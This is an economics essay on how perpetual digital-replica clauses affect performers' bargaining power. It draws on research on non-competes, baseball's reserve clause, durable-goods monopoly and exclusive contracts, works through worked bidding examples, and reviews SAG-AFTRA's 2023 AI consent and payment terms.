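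Over 90% of the changes came from court rulings. In a 1995 Pennsylvania case, an insulation company had fired a salesman for poor performance and then tried to stop him from working for a competitor. The company lost, but the court's reasoning established that non-competes could bind fired employees, and Pennsylvania's score went up. Such rulings are useful to researchers because a dispute over one salesman is unlikely to be related to wage trends in Pennsylvania. The economists also found that politics, union membership and other trends mostly didn't predict the changes.

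The 1.7% loss in the table is for a state whose score rises from 0.66 to 0.81, from the lower quarter of the distribution to the upper quarter. Nearly all the loss was in hourly wages, since people worked about the same hours. The loss was roughly twice as large for women and for non-white workers as for white men.

Johnson and colleagues also estimate that making non-competes unenforceable nationwide would raise average earnings by between 3.5% and 13.7%. The midpoint, 8.6%, is about half of what American workers gain from belonging to a union. This is the study's least certain figure, because nearly every change they observed moved a state's score by 0.15 or less, and a national ban would move most states several times as far. They assume the effect would keep growing in proportion, which is plausible, but they could not test it on the same kind of evidence.

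Earlier research had shown that a worker's pay tends to reflect the best job market since she was hired, because a boom brings outside offers that she can take or use to get a raise. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern only where non-competes were hard to enforce. In strict states, pay depended on the job market when the worker was hired, so someone who started in a recession was still earning a recession wage years later. A performer who sells permanent replica rights for a single payment is in a similar position, except that she can't renegotiate that payment even when her contract for live work comes up for renewal.

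The Minnesota result so far goes against the others. Employers there can't enforce non-competes signed since July 1, 2023, whatever the worker's income. Narayan and Nunn compared Minnesota with a "synthetic Minnesota," a weighted mix of other states whose earnings had moved like Minnesota's before the ban. The estimated effect on new hires' earnings was almost exactly zero.

But the margin of error ran from a 3% loss to a 3% gain, so an effect as large as Oregon's could have gone undetected. The data also cover only one year, and pay in Oregon took three years to respond. It is too early to conclude that the ban failed, although a few more years of the same result would cast some doubt on the larger estimates. Austria's ban for low-wage workers also had limited effects on earnings.

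### Workers who signed nothing

A non-compete can hurt workers who never signed one. If many workers in an industry can't move, firms fill fewer vacancies by hiring from rivals and may advertise fewer jobs. Recruiters also waste time on candidates who turn out to be bound by a non-compete. All workers then get fewer offers, including those who are free to move.

In survey data from *Mobility Constraint Externalities* (Starr, Frake and Agarwal, 2019), workers reported fewer job offers if their state enforced non-competes strictly and their industry used them heavily, even if they had no non-compete themselves. The study compares different places at one time, which is a weakness because places with many non-competes may differ in other ways.

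Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at labor markets that cross a state line. Greater St. Louis, for example, is mostly in Missouri but includes several counties in Illinois. If Illinois courts start enforcing non-competes more strictly, the law hasn't changed for anyone who works on the Missouri side, so any effect on their pay must have spilled over from Illinois. Across 545 border counties, a change in the neighboring state's law had about three quarters as much effect on earnings as a change in the home state's law.

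That's a surprisingly large spillover, and the estimate is imprecise, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect varies across counties as we'd expect of a real spillover. It is largest in counties with a small share of the area's jobs, close to zero in counties with nearly all of them, and much weaker far from a border.

Spillovers also explain how studies of non-competes can appear to contradict each other. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the effect of stricter enforcement on average pay has two parts:

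**dw̄/dθ = γ(w_C − w_F) + (1 − θγ) × dw_F/dθ**

Here w̄ is average pay, θ is how strictly courts enforce non-competes, and γ is the share of workers who have one. Workers with a non-compete earn w_C and free workers earn w_F. The first part is the pay gap between the two groups, which could be positive or negative. The second part is the change in free workers' pay, which is negative if strict enforcement reduces job offers.

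Workers who sign non-competes can earn more than those who don't, even when non-competes lower average pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone would earn $1,000 a week without non-competes. Once courts enforce them, the 18% who sign earn $1,008, and the rest earn $960 because they get fewer offers. A study comparing the two groups would correctly find that signers earn 5% more, but average pay has fallen to $969, and signers earn only $8 more than they would without non-competes.

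The same could happen with replica clauses. If enough extras sign broad ones, studios could fill crowds with copies and hire fewer extras, including fewer of those who refused to be scanned. Nobody has measured this, and the mechanism would differ from that of non-competes, because studios would need fewer people rather than find it harder to recruit them.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

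Employers use non-competes almost as often in states that won't enforce them as in states that will. Using them where they can't be enforced would be pointless if workers knew the law and acted on it.

In *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2018) used their 2014 survey and found that workers with non-competes were less likely to leave for a competitor, even in states where the non-compete had no legal force. These workers didn't seem to get fewer offers from competitors than other workers did, but they turned more of them down. They often gave the non-compete as a reason, particularly if they thought the employer might sue.

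The evidence is correlational, and workers who sign non-competes may already be more loyal or more cautious. But loyalty alone does not easily explain the reasons people gave for refusing job offers. If the contract itself affects workers' behavior, that would also help to explain the Minnesota results, where Narayan and Nunn raise the possibility that having a non-compete matters more than whether a court would uphold it.

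If so, voiding a term may do little unless workers learn that it is void. An actor who believes that a studio owns her voice forever might turn down a video game role to avoid trouble, even if the clause she signed was too vague to enforce. Again, this is only an analogy, and actors with agents would be better informed than most workers.

### The case for non-competes

The main argument for non-competes is that employers invest more in workers who can't take the investment to a rival. In medicine, for example, the owner of a practice can raise a new doctor's income by referring patients to her. But if she can leave and open an office nearby, the patients may follow her, so the owner has a reason to hold back. A non-compete removes that risk, so the owner refers more patients, the doctor earns more, and both are better off.

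Lavetti, Simon and White (2020) found evidence in a survey of physicians that non-competes can raise pay. According to *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers?* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2026), the study found that doctors with non-competes earned 35% more after ten years in a job as a result. The premium depended on time with the same practice rather than on general experience, as one would expect if it came from referrals. The study relies partly on comparing states with different laws, so other differences between those states could affect the result. Doctors also aren't typical workers, since they have scarce skills and can usually afford a lawyer.

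The evidence on how enforcing non-competes affects executives' pay is mixed. In Narayan and Nunn's comparison of earlier work, one study of legal changes found that stricter enforcement lowered executives' pay by 8.2%, and another found that it raised chief executives' pay by 3% to 5%.

*Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (Shi, 2023) explains why an executive might willingly sign a contract that is bad for the economy. Suppose a manager is worth $1 million a year to her employer and more to a rival. Her non-compete lets the employer demand a payment from the rival, say $150,000, for releasing her. An employer that expects such payments can offer her more to sign, so she receives some of the money in advance.

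But the employer doesn't know how much the rival values her. A rival that values her at $1.2 million pays and she moves, but one that values her at only $1.1 million gives up, and she stays in a job where she produces less. Shi combined this model with data on the contracts of American executives. Pay started higher for executives with a non-compete but then grew more slowly. Weighing the lost moves against the extra investment, Shi concluded that the best policy was close to a ban. That conclusion depends on the model's estimate of how much employers would invest without non-competes.

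Two papers from 2026 follow the same people over time, using a U.S. government survey that has tracked a group born in the early 1980s since 1997 and has included questions about non-competes since 2017.

Gopal and colleagues compared people whose new job came with a non-compete to people whose new job didn't. Signing raised pay by about 10% at first and about 5% after six years. High earners got a larger premium, and it lasted. Low earners also got more at first, but their pay then grew more slowly than that of workers who hadn't signed.

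The researchers attribute the lasting premium to informal training. However, they found no increase in formal training, and most of the premium appeared within a year, which seems too soon for training to have raised pay. The premium could be compensation for signing, as they suggest for low earners, or firms with non-competes could pay better anyway. When the researchers looked only at how pay changed as individuals moved into and out of non-competes, the premium was about half as large.

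Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn (2026), in *The Impact of Non-Competes on Wages and Job Tenure*, also studied job changers. They compared workers who moved from a job without a non-compete to a job with one with similar job changers who had no non-compete in either job. Over the next four years, pay grew more slowly for signers without a four-year college degree and faster for signers with a degree. Unlike Gopal and colleagues, they found no clear pay premium at the time of signing, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

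The two papers differ on the initial premium, but both find that low-paid signers fall behind afterwards. Both compare signers with non-signers, so neither can detect a loss shared by everyone in the market. This may explain why graduates appear to gain from signing even though Johnson and colleagues found that strict enforcement lowers pay mainly for better-educated workers.

Gopal and colleagues interpret the pattern with a model in which the difference depends on what workers can afford. A high earner can accept lower pay now in exchange for training and higher pay later. Someone who needs the money for rent can't, so her employer doesn't train her and uses the non-compete only to keep her from leaving. Background actors look more like the second group. A studio that scans an extra for 15 minutes has also invested very little in her, so the best argument for non-competes doesn't apply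 to her replica.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) randomly assigned non-competes at two finance firms. Gopal and colleagues report that removing the non-compete in this experiment raised moves between competing employers by 30% to 57%. Because assignment was random, differences in workers' loyalty or ability can't explain the increase. The experiment is limited, however, to two firms in one industry.

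This is roughly consistent with Gopal and colleagues' smaller result, a 12% reduction in job changes among signers, because their figure covers all job changes, not just those within an industry. In their survey, a little over a third of job changes stayed within an industry. If removing a non-compete raises only those moves, by 30% to 57%, total job changes rise by roughly 10% to 20%.

### Baseball's reserve clause

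Most non-competes last two years or less. Baseball's reserve clause, which American teams used from the 1880s until the mid-1970s, had no effective end, so it is a closer match for a perpetual contract. If a player and his team couldn't agree on a new contract, the team could renew the old one for a year at a salary it chose, within limits. The owners argued that the renewed contract also included the renewal clause, so they could renew it again the next year.

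The clause gave the team the exclusive right to hire the player, and the team could transfer that right by selling his contract to another club without asking him. His alternative was to leave major-league baseball.

Baseball is unusual in that anyone can look up how productive each worker was. In *Pay and Performance in Major League Baseball* (1974), Gerald Scully used this to estimate the markdown directly from 1968 and 1969 season data. He first estimated how much a team's hitting and pitching affected its winning percentage, then how much winning affected its revenue.

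For hitters he used slugging average, the number of bases a player gains per turn at bat. Raising a team's slugging average by one point (0.001) raised its winning percentage by 0.92 points, and each point of winning percentage brought in $10,330 a season. One point of team slugging was therefore worth about $9,500. A hitter who took a tenth of his team's turns at bat and slugged 100 points better than his replacement would have added 10 points to the team's average, or about $95,000 in revenue.

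Scully then subtracted what teams spent on player development and other costs. He found that star players earned about 15% of what they contributed and average players about 20%, a markdown of 80% to 85%. In the wage formula used earlier, a gap that large would require a labor supply elasticity of only about 0.2. The weakest players, however, earned more than they brought in.

These estimates simplify by crediting each player with a fixed share of the team's success. They also leave out fans who came to see a particular star, so stars may have had even larger markdowns. Even if Scully was off by a factor of two, the markdown would be far bigger than any that researchers have found for non-competes. But a non-compete usually lets a worker take jobs outside her employer's industry, while most baseball players had no comparable skill to sell elsewhere.

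The clause ended because of a dispute over its wording. The pitchers Andy Messersmith and Dave McNally played the 1975 season without signing new contracts. That December, an arbitrator, Peter Seitz, ruled that a right to renew for one year allowed only one renewal, so both men were free to sign with any team. In 1976, the players' union and the owners agreed that players could become free agents after six years in the major leagues.

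The average Major League Baseball salary rose from about $45,000 in 1975 to about $144,000 in 1980. Consumer prices rose by about half over those years, so real pay roughly doubled. Free agency was only part of the cause. Baseball's revenue was also growing, and players had won the right to salary arbitration shortly before, which let some who weren't yet free agents cite what free agents earned. Still, a change this fast is hard to explain without competition among the teams.

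The six-year wait was partly the union's choice. Its leader, Marvin Miller, later wrote that he had feared the owners would offer to make every player a free agent every year. With hundreds of players on the market each winter, a team that wanted a shortstop could have made a dozen of them compete for the job. Charlie Finley, who owned the Oakland team, proposed annual free agency for all players, but the other owners turned him down.

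## Does a perpetual replica clause tie a worker to one buyer?

A perpetual replica clause usually does not tie a performer to one buyer. She can still work for anyone, unlike a baseball player under the reserve clause, who could bargain with only one team. But the buyer that holds her replica has less reason to bid for her. She may lose nothing as a result, or as much as she would under a non-compete, depending on how many other buyers want her and whether they can use the replica too. These conclusions come from economic models rather than direct evidence.

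### One day of work for sale

In an example with invented numbers, a performer has one day of work to sell, and each of three studios, A, B and C, would earn $1,000 from it. She can earn $400 teaching if no studio hires her. The studios bid until only one is left, so her pay is the second-highest bid, or $400 if that bid is lower, because otherwise she would teach. All three studios are initially willing to bid $1,000, so she earns $1,000.

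Suppose she has a non-compete with A. B and C can't hire her, so A only has to match what she would earn teaching, and her pay falls to $400.

Now suppose that she has no non-compete but A holds her replica. The replica can do the day's work at a quality worth $700 and costs $50 to run, so A can earn $650 without her. Hiring her would earn A $1,000 minus her pay, so A won't bid more than $350. But B and C don't have the replica and still bid $1,000 each, so she still gets $1,000.

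If C leaves the market, however, B can hire her for $400, because the only rival bid is A's $350, even though B would pay up to $1,000. Without the replica, competition between A and B would have raised her pay to $1,000. The clause costs her the same amount as a non-compete would, although she is free to work for either studio.

In the final case, C returns and A can sublicense the replica to both rivals for $100 per use. Each rival can earn $550 from the replica after paying A and the running cost, so neither will bid more than $450 for the performer, and she gets $450 even though three studios could hire her.

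| Situation | A's highest bid | B's highest bid | C's highest bid | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Non-compete with A | $1,000 | Can't bid | Can't bid | $400 |
| A holds the replica | $350 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A holds the replica, and C has left | $350 | $1,000 | None | $400 |
| A sublicenses the replica for $100 | $350 | $450 | $450 | $450 |

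### Buyers, sublicenses and better software

To earn $1,000, the performer needs two buyers who don't have her replica, because they will bid each other up to that amount. If there is only one, it can hire her for $400. Even in a large market, she could be left with only one such buyer if she gives the same clause to each studio that hires her. A merger between B and C would also leave her with one.

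If A sublicenses the replica, the performer's pay depends on the fee. Each extra dollar A charges raises B's and C's bids for her by a dollar, until at $650 they would gain nothing from the replica and would bid $1,000 again. A might well charge that much, because whichever studio failed to hire her would be willing to pay it. Transferability therefore hurts her most when the fee is low, perhaps because two companies hold transferable replicas and undercut each other. If the replica were free, like Scott Jacqmein's avatar on TikTok, every studio would bid only $350, and she would spend the day teaching.

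*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds the same link in a model of the whole economy. Workers whom AI can replace compete with it for jobs, so their wages depend on its price. As AI gets more productive, their wages fall even while total output rises.

Her pay also depends on the quality of the replica. When A and B are the only studios, a replica worth $300 lowers her pay to $750, and one worth $500 lowers it to $550. Her pay falls to $400 once the replica is worth $650. A replica worth less than its $50 running cost has no effect, which may be why many people have signed broad clauses without noticing any harm. But a studio with perpetual rights benefits from every later improvement in the software, so the same clause could cost a performer nothing this year and $600 per day of work in ten years.

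All of this assumes that no other performer could fill the role. If hundreds of people could fill it equally well, the studios would not have bid $1,000 for any of them. An extra already earns the union minimum or close to the least she would accept, so a replica of her can't lower her day rate much. The replica is more likely to reduce the number of days she works.

### When a replica makes the person more valuable

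A replica could also raise demand for the performer, for example by making her better known. Suppose A uses her replica in a few films, and a live day with her is then worth $1,300 to every studio. If all three studios bid, she gets $1,300 and is glad she signed.

If only A and B are bidding, the extra fame doesn't make up for the loss. A can now earn $1,300 by hiring her, before paying her, or $650 without her. It therefore bids up to $650, and B can hire her for that amount. That's better than $400 but well below the $1,000 she earned before she signed. A live day would have to be worth $1,650 for the clause to leave her no worse off.

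She does better if the replica is most useful when she also performs. Suppose A plans a film in which she plays a grandmother and her replica plays the same woman at 20. If A would earn $1,850 from using both and $650 from the replica alone, A will bid up to $1,200 for her. B bids $1,000, so her pay stays at $1,000 even with only two studios in the market.

Audiences might also pay extra for a performance they know is live. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts a premium market for work that buyers can verify as human. But it argues that the main customers would be people made rich by owning AI infrastructure, and that workers whose tasks are easy to standardize would face more competition. This premium would probably help a stage actor more than someone who reads station announcements.

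### Being able to quit

Some work has only one possible buyer. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, describes a voice actor who had played a part in a well-known video game. The company later needed pick-ups, which are short additional recordings to fix or extend the original ones. According to the actor, it cloned their voice instead of hiring them again. The actor was pursuing a legal case, so the company may not have had permission, but the actor would have lost the same work under a valid license.

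No other studio needed lines for that character, so more bidders wouldn't have helped the actor. The bidding example understates what the actor lost, because it assumes a lone buyer pays only what the worker could earn elsewhere. An actor whose voice is already in a nearly finished game can usually ask for more than that, since the company can't easily finish the game without them.

Hart and Moore (1991) analyzed this kind of bargaining power in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. They consider an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project that needs both equipment and his own skill. If he quits, the lender can take the equipment but not his skill. They call equipment alienable, meaning that someone else can own it, and human capital inalienable.

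Suppose the project earns 10 in each period and the equipment is worthless without the entrepreneur. He can credibly agree to pay the lender 8 in the current period and keep 2, because the lender can seize that period's earnings if he doesn't pay. But he can't credibly promise the same for the next period. When that period begins, he can threaten to leave, and the lender, who would get nothing without him, will let him keep 5.

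A worker's ability to withhold her labor partly protects her from a bad contract she has signed. An unknown actor might agree to make five sequels for very little, but if the first film is a hit, she can threaten not to turn up for the second. The studio may then decide to pay her more, even if its contract is valid.

A perpetual replica clause weakens this protection because the studio keeps the replica when the actor leaves, much as the lender keeps the equipment. Suppose the lender in Hart and Moore's example could earn 7 from a replica of the entrepreneur. Under their bargaining rules, the lender would accept no less than 7, so the entrepreneur would keep 3 instead of 5. A replica that could earn only 4 would make no difference, because the lender can already get 5 by making a deal and so couldn't credibly threaten to use the replica. A mediocre replica can therefore leave the worker's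 pay unchanged when one buyer bargains with one worker, even though it lowers pay when two studios are bidding.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making more human capital alienable. One of their examples is a café chain whose managers know what their neighborhoods like to eat. If only the manager has this knowledge, it is more efficient for her to own the café, because ownership rewards her for learning more. If software can extract the knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge. They warn that this could leave people with less reason to invest in their skills.

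*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how refined prompts and collections of good examples can preserve a worker's judgment for her employer, which keeps them after she leaves. Her threat to quit is then weaker, because the employer would lose less if she left. The paper is about know-how rather than faces or voices, but a digital replica affects a worker's bargaining position in the same way.

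### Selling something that lasts

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that a monopolist selling a good that never wears out could charge no more than the competitive price. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains the reasoning. After selling to the customers who will pay the most, the monopolist can make more money by selling to others at a lower price. Customers expect this and wait, so if the seller can change its price quickly, even the first customers won't pay much more than the good costs to produce.

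A performer has a monopoly on her own likeness, and a permanent license to use her replica never wears out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that permanent use is worth $3,000 to one studio and $1,000 to another. She wants to charge the first studio $3,000, but after that sale she could make another $1,000 by lowering her price for the second. The first studio knows this, so it waits, and she sells to both for about $1,000 each.

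She earns more by renting. Suppose a year's use is worth $300 to the first studio and $100 to the second. She can charge $300 every year. Cutting the price to $100 would attract the second studio but lose her $200 from the first, so neither studio has reason to expect a cut. At an interest rate of 10%, $300 a year is worth $3,000 in total, while selling permanent licenses would earn her $2,000. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, a monopolist earns less by selling a durable good than by renting it out.

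This argument is weaker for stars, who negotiate each deal separately and can charge each studio a different price. It applies better to an avatar marketplace, where every buyer sees the same list price.

Unlike Coase's monopolist, a performer also has to worry that her replica will compete with her own labor. In the bidding example with two studios, a permanent license lowers her pay to $400 for as long as the replica remains useful. If the license expires after three years, studio A no longer has an alternative to hiring her and bids $1,000 again. Renting therefore keeps up the price of the replica and lets her pay for live work recover.

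Coase also suggested that the seller could keep its price up by making a credible commitment about future output. A performer could do this by granting exclusive rights to her replica. The first studio might then pay $3,000 because she has promised not to license the replica to anyone else, but that promise creates a different risk for her.

### Exclusive rights to the replica

In 1987, the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a seller and a customer can both agree to a contract that keeps out a lower-cost rival. Suppose a machine is worth $100 to the customer and costs the seller $50 to make. A rival may appear later, and its cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100. Without a contract, a rival with a cost below $50 wins the sale at a price of about $50. Otherwise the seller charges $100. The customer therefore saves $25 on average.

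The seller now offers a contract with a price of $75 and a $50 penalty for buying elsewhere. The customer saves $25 for certain, so the contract is no worse than waiting. But a rival must charge $25 or less to make up for the penalty, so a rival that could make the machine for $30 stays out of the market, even though the seller's cost is $50. The seller's average profit rises from $25 to about $31.

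A non-compete can work the same way. In Shi's model of executives' contracts, a rival employer pays for the worker's release. An ordinary replica clause can't have this effect because B owes A nothing for hiring the performer. But if A has exclusive rights to her replica, B may have to pay A for the parts of a production that need a replica.

In another version of the three-studio example, every production needs her replica for stunts and foreign-language versions, and is worthless without it. If A has exclusive rights to the replica and charges its rivals $600, B and C can bid only $400 for her live work. She then earns exactly what she would under a non-compete. Adding a fourth or fifth studio wouldn't help her, because they would also have to pay A.

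That example is extreme. If a production without the replica would still be worth $800, A can't charge more than $200, and B and C will bid at least $800 for her. The harm from exclusive rights is therefore limited by how much the replica adds to other studios' productions. That is probably not much for most actors today, but it could be a lot for a voice actor whose clients expect to generate new lines at any hour.

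Spier and Whinston's *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (1995) found that Aghion and Bolton's result disappears if the parties can renegotiate, because they can waive the penalty when a more efficient rival arrives. The result returns when the model also includes investment. Renegotiation would help the performer only a little anyway. A might reduce its fee rather than see a profitable film canceled, but any fee B still paid would go to A, not to her.

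### Won't workers charge for what they lose?

Someone who knows that a clause will lower her future pay should ask for more money before signing it. In the market with two studios, the clause loses the performer $600 for each day of work, so she should refuse to sign for less than that. A gains $650 a day, because it used to bid away all its profit and can now earn $650 from the replica. Since A can afford to pay her up to $650, the clause leaves her slightly better off if she bargains well.

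In this respect a replica clause looks better than a non-compete. A non-compete in the same market moves $600 from the performer to A and produces nothing, so fully compensating her would take A's entire gain. In practice, a non-compete might also encourage A to train her. The replica adds output because A can use it on the same day that the performer works for B.

The objection is strong for actors who have good agents and other offers. It also fits the finding by Starr and colleagues that workers who learned about a non-compete before accepting the job earned more than those who learned later. But the objection assumes that the worker knows about the term, estimates its value, and can wait for a better offer. It also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the deal.

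*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of voice actors, describes one who learned only after recording an audiobook that an exhibit to the contract allowed voice replication. In other cases, clients treated email threads as granting full rights, including a perpetual license. None of these actors could have charged for a term they didn't know about.

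Another actor learned that a large technology company had licensed their voice to other platforms, and tried to renegotiate but failed. In Hart and Moore's model, the entrepreneur can renegotiate because the lender still needs him, but this actor had presumably already supplied everything the company needed.

Suppose a performer signs before replicas are any good, and she and the studio both think there is a 10% chance that hers will ever be worth using. If a usable replica would cost her $600, a fair price for the clause is $60. If the technology fails, she keeps the $60 and loses nothing. If it succeeds, she loses $600 and has only the $60 to offset it. The price is fair on average, but she can't spread the risk over thousands of performers as a studio can.

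The bet is unfair if the studio knows more than she does. If the studio believes the chance is 30%, it values the right at about $195 but can still buy it for $60.

A performer might learn about a studio's plans from its insistence on a perpetual term. *The role of contracts in industrial organisation theory*, a London School of Economics thesis, considers a seller who knows more than its customer about whether a rival will appear. The contract's length may reveal what the seller knows, so a contract with an end date can be the better choice. By analogy, a studio that refuses any end date may reveal that it expects to use the replica. But if lawyers ask for perpetual rights on every project, as Murphy suggests they do, a performer can learn very little from the request.

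In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur can borrow only a limited amount because he can't commit to keep working for the lender. Most workers are in the same position, and few banks would lend an unknown actor money against her future roles. She can sell a replica today, unlike her future work. This may help if she is behind on her rent, but her need for cash also means she will accept a low price.

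Suppose the clause will cost a worker $600 a year for ten years. If she can borrow at 5%, she should refuse anything below about $4,600. If her alternative is credit card debt at 25%, about $2,100 is enough. Even if she understands the contract perfectly, she may sell the replica for less than half of what it would be worth to her if she could borrow at 5%.

The worker can charge for the loss only if refusing the clause would prevent it. If only studio A asks for the clause, she can turn it down and keep earning $1,000 from the others. If every studio requires the clause to hire her, refusing means going back to teaching, so she would sign for very little even though she knew exactly what the clause would cost her.

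*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) contains the closest existing model of how a replica clause could harm workers who didn't sign one. A company employs several workers over two periods and trains an AI system on records of what they do in the first. In the second period, the system lets the company produce something even if a job is vacant. This improves the company's outside option, so it pays the workers less. If the workers foresee this, they hold back some of their knowledge in the first period. Output then falls, sometimes enough to leave the company worse off too.

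Giving each worker ownership of her own data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose two support agents each produce $1,000 a week, and each gets half of what the company would lose if she left. Without AI, each gets $500. Now suppose an AI system trained on either agent's records could do $600 worth of either job, and a second set of records wouldn't improve it. If one agent refuses to sell her records, the company can use her colleague's, so her own are worth nothing to the company and she gains nothing by refusing. The company would lose only $400 if she left, so her pay falls to $200. The same is true of her colleague. If they could refuse together, the company would have no AI system, and each could still get $500.

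These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's extreme case, in which workers' data are perfect substitutes. Extras are close to that case, since a studio that needs a crowd doesn't care much whose faces are in it. Stars are the opposite, because a replica of one is a poor substitute for another. Support workers are probably closer to extras. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* describes a rollout of an assistant, trained on successful workers' conversations, to more than 5,000 support workers. It raised average productivity by 15%, and novices gained the most. A company with such an assistant loses less when one of its best workers quits, whether or not her conversations were in the training data.

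Workers don't seem to expect this problem. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers and told a randomly chosen group that employers could train AI systems on data from workplace monitoring. The people who learned this became less willing to share what they knew. The policy they supported most was a right to sell their own data, which 70% of them favored. In the model, that right can leave workers worse off than if the AI had never existed.

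Workers may even sign without being paid to. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopoly with 100 customers and a rival that needs 15 of them to survive. The monopoly can keep the rival out by getting 86 customers to promise not to buy from the rival. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the rival to fail, so she loses nothing by signing, and the monopoly doesn't have to pay her. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) similarly finds that fees for leaving a contract can keep out a rival, however efficient, when no single customer matters to it.

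An extra could reason the same way. If she expects the other 99 people on set to accept a scan, she will expect the studio to fill its future crowds with their replicas. If she refuses, she loses today's job without saving any later ones. If all 100 extras think this, the studio gets 100 replicas for no additional pay, although the extras could have demanded a good price by bargaining together.

### Which clauses resemble a non-compete?

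A replica clause resembles a non-compete if the holder can use it to stop other buyers from using something they need, or to charge them for using it. If the clause only gives buyers an alternative to hiring the worker, it is more like the sale of a competing product. The table applies this test to perpetual clauses whose other terms differ.

| Perpetual clause | Effect on bids for live work | Closest comparison |
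|---|---|---|
| One production only, replica not exclusive | Little, except for reshoots and pick-ups | Selling a recording |
| Any production, not exclusive or transferable | The holder bids less | Selling a competing product to one customer |
| Any production, transferable, not exclusive | Every buyer bids less if the replica is cheap | Selling a competing product to the whole market |
| Exclusive rights to the replica, which other productions need | Other buyers must pay the holder, so they bid less | A non-compete that rivals can pay to lift |
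| Any of these, plus exclusive rights to the worker's live performances | Other buyers can't bid | A non-compete, or the reserve clause if it never ends |

The closest comparison doesn't determine how much a worker loses. A cheap, transferable replica of a voice actor could cost her more than a one-year non-compete, even though it leaves her free to work for anyone.

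## What have performers' unions won, and what gaps remain?

Under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, a studio can own a performer's digital replica forever, but it needs her consent again for each new production and usually has to pay her. Equity, the British performers' union, negotiated a similar rule in 2026. On productions that follow these contracts, a perpetual replica clause is much weaker than its wording suggests.

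The protection has two large gaps. A studio can refuse to hire a performer who won't agree to a scan, and the contracts bind only companies that have signed them. Nobody has measured whether the terms have raised pay, so any claim about their effect on bargaining rests on economic models.

### Scanning and paying an actor under the 2023 terms

The agreement that ended SAG-AFTRA's 118-day strike in November 2023 has different rules for digital replicas depending on their origin. An employment-based digital replica is made in connection with the performer's job on a particular production. An independently created digital replica is made outside any such job and used in a production where the performer isn't otherwise working. A performer might own such a replica and license it to producers herself.

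A producer that wants to scan an actor hired for a film must give her 48 hours' notice, or tell her when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). She must agree in a separate document, or in a part of her contract that she signs or initials separately. Printing the term in bold isn't enough, according to *A.I. Consent* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin for members. If the scan takes place on a day when she has no other work for the producer, she generally gets at least a day's pay.

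A producer also needs a performer's consent to put her replica in a scene she never performed, and the consent must include a "reasonably specific" description of the use. She can give this consent in her original contract. The producer doesn't need it if the footage stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded." This exception allows routine fixes, but it also leaves room for disputes about what counts as the script.

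The fee depends on how long the actor would have taken to do the work herself. If she earns a hypothetical $1,500 a day and the replica's scenes would have taken her three days, she gets $4,500. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith, using objective criteria. The studio still saves on crew and locations, but it can't use a replica to undercut the actor's daily rate. But she gets nothing extra if her salary would have covered those days anyway, or if the replica appears in a scene that she also performed in person.

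Using a replica in a different film requires new consent at the time of use and a separate negotiation over pay. The contract has one exception, for projects that the producer can already name. A studio planning two sequels could get an actor's consent for both when it hires her for the first film, but only if it describes how it will use the replica in each and employs her in each. The studio therefore can't use this exception to make a sequel without her unless she dies before production begins. For a television series, the producer has to identify each episode and describe the replica's part in it.

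The minimum fee for another film is the union's rate for a day performer, plus any residuals, the payments performers get when a film or show runs again or moves to a new market. The booklet doesn't apply the day-counting rule here, so the guaranteed minimum for even a large role may be one day's pay. A star would refuse that offer, but an unknown actor could easily end up with only the minimum.

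Well-paid performers have fewer guarantees. The contract requires no extra payment for replica use if the actor's pay on the original film reached a cutoff, which the 2023 terms raised to $80,000. These actors still have to consent, and the union evidently expects them to bargain for a fee themselves.

Background actors have the same right to refuse use of their replicas in another production, where the minimum fee is one day's pay at their own rate. In the original film, the producer owes a background actor an extra fee only for using the replica in a principal role. The rules also don't cover "tiling," in which a studio films one group of extras in several positions and combines the shots into a larger crowd.

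Extras also won some job protection. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* says a producer who would have hired an extra for a week can't scan her and use the copy instead. Nor can a studio count replicas toward the number of extras it must hire on union terms. The 2023 agreement raised that number on the West Coast, which the union projected would add 10,700 days of covered work a year. The first rule looks hard to enforce, because an extra would have to show that a studio had planned to hire her for more days than it did. The quota rule probably protects more work, because it applies whatever the studio planned.

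### How consent changes the bidding

In the earlier example with two studios, studio A held a performer's replica and could earn $650 without her. So it would bid at most $350 for a day of her live work, and studio B could hire her for the $400 she would earn by teaching, instead of $1,000. If A needs her consent for each new production, she can refuse, and A has no alternative to hiring her. Both studios then bid $1,000 again, and A's perpetual right to store the replica costs her nothing.

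A minimum fee helps her even if she has already consented. Suppose A must pay her $300 each time it uses the replica. A's profit from the replica falls to $350, so A bids up to $650 for her live work, and B hires her at that price. She earns $650 from B and $300 from A on the same day, for a total of $950, which is nearly as much as she made before she had a replica.

These results assume that A can't punish the actor for refusing. But a studio that wants to use her replica in one film and hire her for another could refuse to hire her unless she consents to the replica.

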